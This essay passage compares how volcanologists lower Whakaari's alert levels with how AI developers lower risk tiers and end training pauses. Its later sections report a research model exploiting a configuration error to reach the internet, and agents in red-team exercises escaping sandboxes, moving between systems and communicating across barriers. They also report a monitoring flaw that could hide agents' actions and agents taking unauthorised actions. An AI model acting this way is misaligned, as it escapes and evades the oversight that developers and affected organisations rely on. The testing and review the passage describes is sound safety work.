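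How long to wait before lowering a level depends on how often an ongoing eruption produces visible ash. Suppose a weakly erupting volcano produces it on one day in five. The chance of four consecutive days without ash is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so four such days are weak evidence that the eruption has ended. The chance of 28 such days is about 0.2 percent. If the volcano produced ash on nine days in ten, the chance of four days without it would be only 1 in 10,000. Real eruptions produce ash in spells, so the wait should be longer than this arithmetic implies.

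The definition of an alert level can also indicate whether volcanic activity is rising or falling. The USGS definitions of Normal and Advisory do this, but the definition of Watch does not. It refers to "heightened or escalating unrest" or an eruption with limited hazards, and neither describes a volcano that has just stopped erupting and dropped from Warning to Watch. New Zealand gives the direction in its bulletins instead, and GeoNet's official list, *Volcanic Activity Bulletins*, marks each entry "Raised", "Lowered" or "Remains".

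Written criteria let the person who signs the bulletin point to a rule that others agreed on beforehand. According to Takagi and Yamasato, Japanese officials apply each volcano's written criteria to lowering levels as well as raising them. Lowering can still be slow, and Ontake did not return to Level 1 until almost three years after it erupted. The experimental forecasting system that the Auckland team built for Whakaari has the most exact rule. It cancels an alert once its forecast has stayed below the trigger for 48 hours. Anyone can check whether the system followed that rule, but the rule governs only the system's own alerts, not the official level.

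### Why the lowering trigger should be lower

The cost-loss rule gives one probability above which a protective action is worth taking. If officials also used that probability to decide when to end the action, people near a volcano whose risk hovered around it would have to leave and return every few days. Including the cost of each change in the calculation gives two thresholds, a higher one for starting the action and a lower one for ending it.

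Suppose keeping a small town evacuated costs €1 million a day and an eruption would cause an avoidable loss of €500 million. Each move, out or back, costs €5 million, and people usually stay in one place for about 20 days between moves.

1. If moving were free, evacuation would pay above 1 ÷ 500, or 0.2 percent a day.
2. Spread over 20 days, each move costs €0.25 million a day.
3. Starting an evacuation therefore costs €1.25 million a day, and pays when the daily chance of an eruption is above 1.25 ÷ 500, or 0.25 percent.
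4. Ending it saves €1 million a day but costs €0.25 million for the move, which leaves €0.75 million. That is worth doing when the daily chance is below 0.75 ÷ 500, or 0.15 percent.

Officials should raise the level when P > (C + S ÷ D) ÷ L and lower it when P < (C − S ÷ D) ÷ L, where P is the daily probability of the harmful event, C is the daily cost of protection, S is the cost of changing the level, D is the number of days between changes, and L is the loss that protection would prevent. When P is between these two thresholds, they should leave the level unchanged.

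The table applies both approaches to eight invented estimates, each of which stands for five days.

| Period | Chance of eruption per day | Residents, with one trigger at 0.20% | Residents, with triggers at 0.25% and 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | Home | Home |
| 2 | 0.22% | Away | Home |
| 3 | 0.18% | Home | Home |
| 4 | 0.26% | Away | Away |
| 5 | 0.19% | Home | Away |
| 6 | 0.21% | Away | Away |
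| 7 | 0.17% | Home | Away |
| 8 | 0.14% | Home | Home |

With one trigger, residents move six times and spend 15 days away. The total cost is €64.5 million, made up of €30 million for the moves, €15 million for the days away and €19.5 million for the average loss from an eruption while they are at home. With two triggers, they move twice and spend 20 days away. The total cost is €46 million, made up of €10 million for the moves, €20 million for the days away and €16 million for the average loss.

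The gap between the triggers depends heavily on how long each state lasts, which officials have to guess. If each state lasted 100 days, they would raise the level at 0.21 percent and lower it at 0.19, almost a single trigger. If each lasted five days, the lowering trigger would be zero, because such a short lull wouldn't justify moving people home and back again. Few observatories can tell a 0.15 percent chance from a 0.25 percent chance, but officials can still apply the idea by requiring clearer evidence of calm to lower the level than the evidence of danger that led them to raise it.

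### Whakaari in 2025 and 2026

Whakaari's alert level changed at least ten times in under 19 months, so its history is a good record of how scientists make these decisions in practice. Level 2 means moderate to heightened unrest, and level 3 means a minor eruption.

| Date | Alert level | Aviation colour |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2025 | Raised to 3 | Stayed orange |
| 9 June 2025 | Lowered to 2 | Yellow |
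| 30 October 2025 | Raised to 3 | Orange |
| Between mid-November 2025 and 12 March 2026 | Lowered to 2 | Yellow |
| 12 March 2026 | Raised to 3 | Orange |
| 17 March 2026 | Lowered to 2 | Yellow |
| 24 March 2026 | Raised to 3 | Orange |
| About a week later | Lowered to 2 | Stayed orange |
| 21 October 2026 | Raised to 3 | Orange |
| 2 November 2026 | Lowered to 2 | Yellow |

The April 2025 increase followed months of increasingly frequent ash in the steam plume, with occasional signs of explosions (GeoNet, *More frequent ash emissions and occasional explosive activity at Whakaari/White Island*, 2025). By late May, cameras and satellites had detected no major ash for two weeks, but the scientists kept the level at 3 because bad weather had stopped them from flying over the vent and satellites can miss small amounts of ash (GeoNet, *Eruptive activity declining at Whakaari/White Island*,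 2025). They lowered the level on 9 June, after four weeks without detectable ash and a flight that day on which they confirmed that the eruption had stopped (GeoNet, *No further detections of ash emissions at Whakaari/White Island*, 2025).

They lowered the level much faster the following March. A weak eruption on 12 March 2026 dropped ash on the crater floor, and Bay of Plenty Times' *Whakaari eruption over with alert level back to 2* (2026) mentions cancelled flights at Tauranga Airport. On 16 March, scientists flew over the island, saw no new ash leaving the vent, and measured elevated gas, though less than during the previous year's eruptions. They lowered the level the next day, and the duty volcanologist, Oliver Lamb, warned that activity "could re-escalate with little or no warning" (1XX, *Whakaari/White Island Downgraded to Volcanic Alert Level Two*, 2026).

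At 5:35 p.m. on 24 March, a week after that warning, Whakaari erupted for two minutes and sent dark ash about 1,300 metres up. The lowering was still correct under the scheme's definitions, because the level describes current activity and the eruption of 12 March had ended. Winson's team would probably have had to choose between the labels "premature" and "almost". Waiting four weeks, as in 2025, would have kept the level at 3 until after the second eruption, but might have disrupted flights more. The difference between levels 2 and 3 should have mattered little to anyone deciding whether to land on the island, since the fatal 2019 eruption also began at level 2.

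The scientists next lowered the level about a week after the 24 March eruption, before they had managed an observation flight. This time they kept the aviation colour at orange because, as the duty volcanologist Agnes Mazot explained, "the likelihood of further ash emission remains elevated" (1XX's *Whakaari/White Island Volcanic Alert Level Lowered*). With two scales, they could report that the eruption had stopped without telling pilots that the ash hazard had passed. But a reader who saw level 2 beside orange would need to know that the level described only current activity, while the colour allowed for possible further ash.

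In October, the scientists left the level at 2 through several days of intermittent weak ash, and raised it on the 21st once the ash became continuous. A year earlier, a "possible" eruption in which satellites found no ash had been enough for level 3. The scientists may have been more concerned about a sudden blast than steady ash emissions, but an outsider could not have predicted both decisions from the level definitions.

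On 2 November they lowered the alert level back to 2, four days after the last ash. SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) reports that satellites had found no sulphur dioxide for a week, although a tourist flight on 31 October had recorded a large plume of steam and gas that might have contained a little ash. Four days seems short compared with the four weeks of 2025. It is easier to defend for an eruption that had been producing ash continuously, because a sudden absence of ash is then stronger evidence that the eruption has ended than it would be at a volcano that produces ash only now and then.

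### A level that reflects missing instruments

No instruments work on Whakaari, so scientists rely on cameras on the mainland 48 km away, satellites and occasional flights. On a flight in June 2025, they found that the vent had cooled from 465°C to 107°C in seven weeks. They also saw fresh impact craters nearby but could not tell when they had formed. GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island activity limited to steam and gas emissions* (2025) explains that the scientists judged activity to be low but kept the level at 2, partly because they had no real-time data from the island.

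Earth Sciences New Zealand, which took over volcano monitoring from GNS Science in mid-2025, later turned this judgement into a rule. Its scientists can't distinguish level 1 from level 2 without data from the island, so they are keeping the level at 2 or higher "until on-island monitoring is reinstated" (1XX's *Whakaari Keeps Rumbling as Two-Year Eruption Cycle Continues*). The level was still 2 in August 2026, although gas emissions had been declining since December 2024 and there had been no eruption since March.

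The rule follows the same reasoning as the USGS policy of not calling an uninstrumented volcano Normal, and it accurately reflects what the scientists know. But it means that level 2 can indicate either that Whakaari is restless or that nobody can see well enough to tell. Scientists explain this in the bulletins, but someone who reads only the number can't tell which applies. However quiet the volcano is, the level can't return to 1 without new equipment. This probably matters little on an uninhabited island, but residents of a town below a volcano could face restrictions for years because an agency had not replaced a seismometer. A separate mark for poor monitoring would avoid this, and would show officials that money for instruments might end the alert.

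### How an AI tier can fall

A volcano can become less active, but a trained model does not lose abilities in storage. If anything, better elicitation will reveal more of them. A developer can therefore lower a model's tier only if it learns that its earlier assessment was too high or if it changes the tier's definition. Better safeguards can reduce the remaining risk, and so allow looser restrictions, but they do not change a tier defined by ability.

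New evidence matters most after a precautionary classification. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, further tests might have shown that it was not, but they confirmed the suspicion.

A developer should need more than one good result to clear a model. In the earlier invented example, a clean test left a 12.5 percent chance that the model had the dangerous ability, and a second, independent clean test left about 4.5 percent. A developer that adds safeguards above 10 percent and removes them below 5 percent would have to run both tests. Developers have little reason to run them, because they usually have newer models that need the same safeguards anyway. Precautionary classifications may therefore last much longer than the doubt that produced them, which most hurts users whose legitimate work the safeguards block.

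The trigger for lowering a level should be much lower for some safeguards than for others. If a developer relaxes its refusals too early, it can tighten them again within days, as the scientists at Whakaari raised the level again after a week. If it relaxes security and someone steals the weights, raising the level again won't get them back. In the formula, the value of S for security would include the chance of such a theft, which could reduce the trigger to zero.

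**Redefinition.** A model's tier can also fall because its developer rewrites the scheme. When OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in April 2025, any model rated Medium lost that rating, even though its capabilities had not changed. That year OpenAI also removed persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do, from the risks it tracks under the framework.

OpenAI tracks only dangers that are measurable and whose harm is immediate or irreversible, so it has a plausible case for leaving persuasion out. False beliefs usually spread gradually, and researchers would struggle to attribute a particular death or financial loss to them. But an election swung by machine-written messages would be hard to undo, and a danger without a threshold has no point at which anyone must act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still covers the subject under the heading "Harmful manipulation"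 and has a chapter on how the company updates the framework and approves changes.

New Zealand also changed its definitions when it merged its two schemes in 2014. Level 2 had meant an eruption at frequently active volcanoes, and after the merger it meant unrest at any volcano. The volcanoes themselves had not changed, and the observatory could explain the new meaning to users before the scheme took effect. AI developers could do something similar by rating their current models under both the old and new definitions on the day they switch. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as Astra approached the top level. If the new framework raises the threshold for Critical, Astra could drop a tier without becoming less capable.

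### How OpenAI ended its training pauses

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are closer to a volcano alert that scientists raise and later lower, because the company stopped work over a danger and then had to decide when to restart. Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might be Critical | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
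| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |
| Length | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Before restarting | Stronger isolation, attacks by testers on its own systems, wider monitoring; for the largest run, also smaller trials and more evidence of alignment | Escape attempts by teams of AI agents, repairs, tighter network limits, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
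| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI lifted the August restrictions in stages. The attack also reached four services that the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Safety and alignment work moved to more secure environments first. This resembles Montserrat's zones, because staff could restart low-risk work without waiting for a decision on all of it.

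For the largest run, OpenAI named the kinds of evidence it wanted but not how much would be enough. It planned to assess the behaviour of models in smaller training runs, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". An outsider could not have used that list to predict the restart on 28 August or to object to it. Four days later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, so it had eased restrictions while the tier was rising. Both decisions make sense if the safeguards had improved by more than the danger had grown. OpenAI was in the best position to judge whether they had, but it also had the strongest incentive to believe so.

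In September, OpenAI could have resumed training as soon as it had corrected the configuration error. But it first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October. By requiring more than a fix for the original fault, it in effect set its trigger for lowering the level below its trigger for raising it.

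OpenAI still reported meeting only a modest standard. In the statement The Tribune quotes, it claimed only that its testers had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out harder routes, or routes that monitors would notice only after the agent was online. The result also depends on how hard the attacking agents tried, just as a clean evaluation depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities.

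OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity, and had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

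Two separate reviews can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose a company's own testers find 10 flaws, an outside team finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The outside team found 40 percent of the flaws on the company's list, so its 8 are probably about 40 percent of the total, which would be 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. If both teams tended to look in the same places, the true number would be higher. Before restarting, a developer could publish this estimate alongside a limit on remaining flaws that it had set in advance.

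AI developers are under pressure to lower a level too soon, whereas volcanologists have reasons to hold one too long. A developer loses money and falls behind its rivals every day it pauses, and OpenAI described its August measures as a "great cost". Written criteria mainly protect a volcanologist who lowers a level in good faith. For a developer, they would matter more as a restraint, especially if outside reviewers had to confirm the repairs before training resumed.
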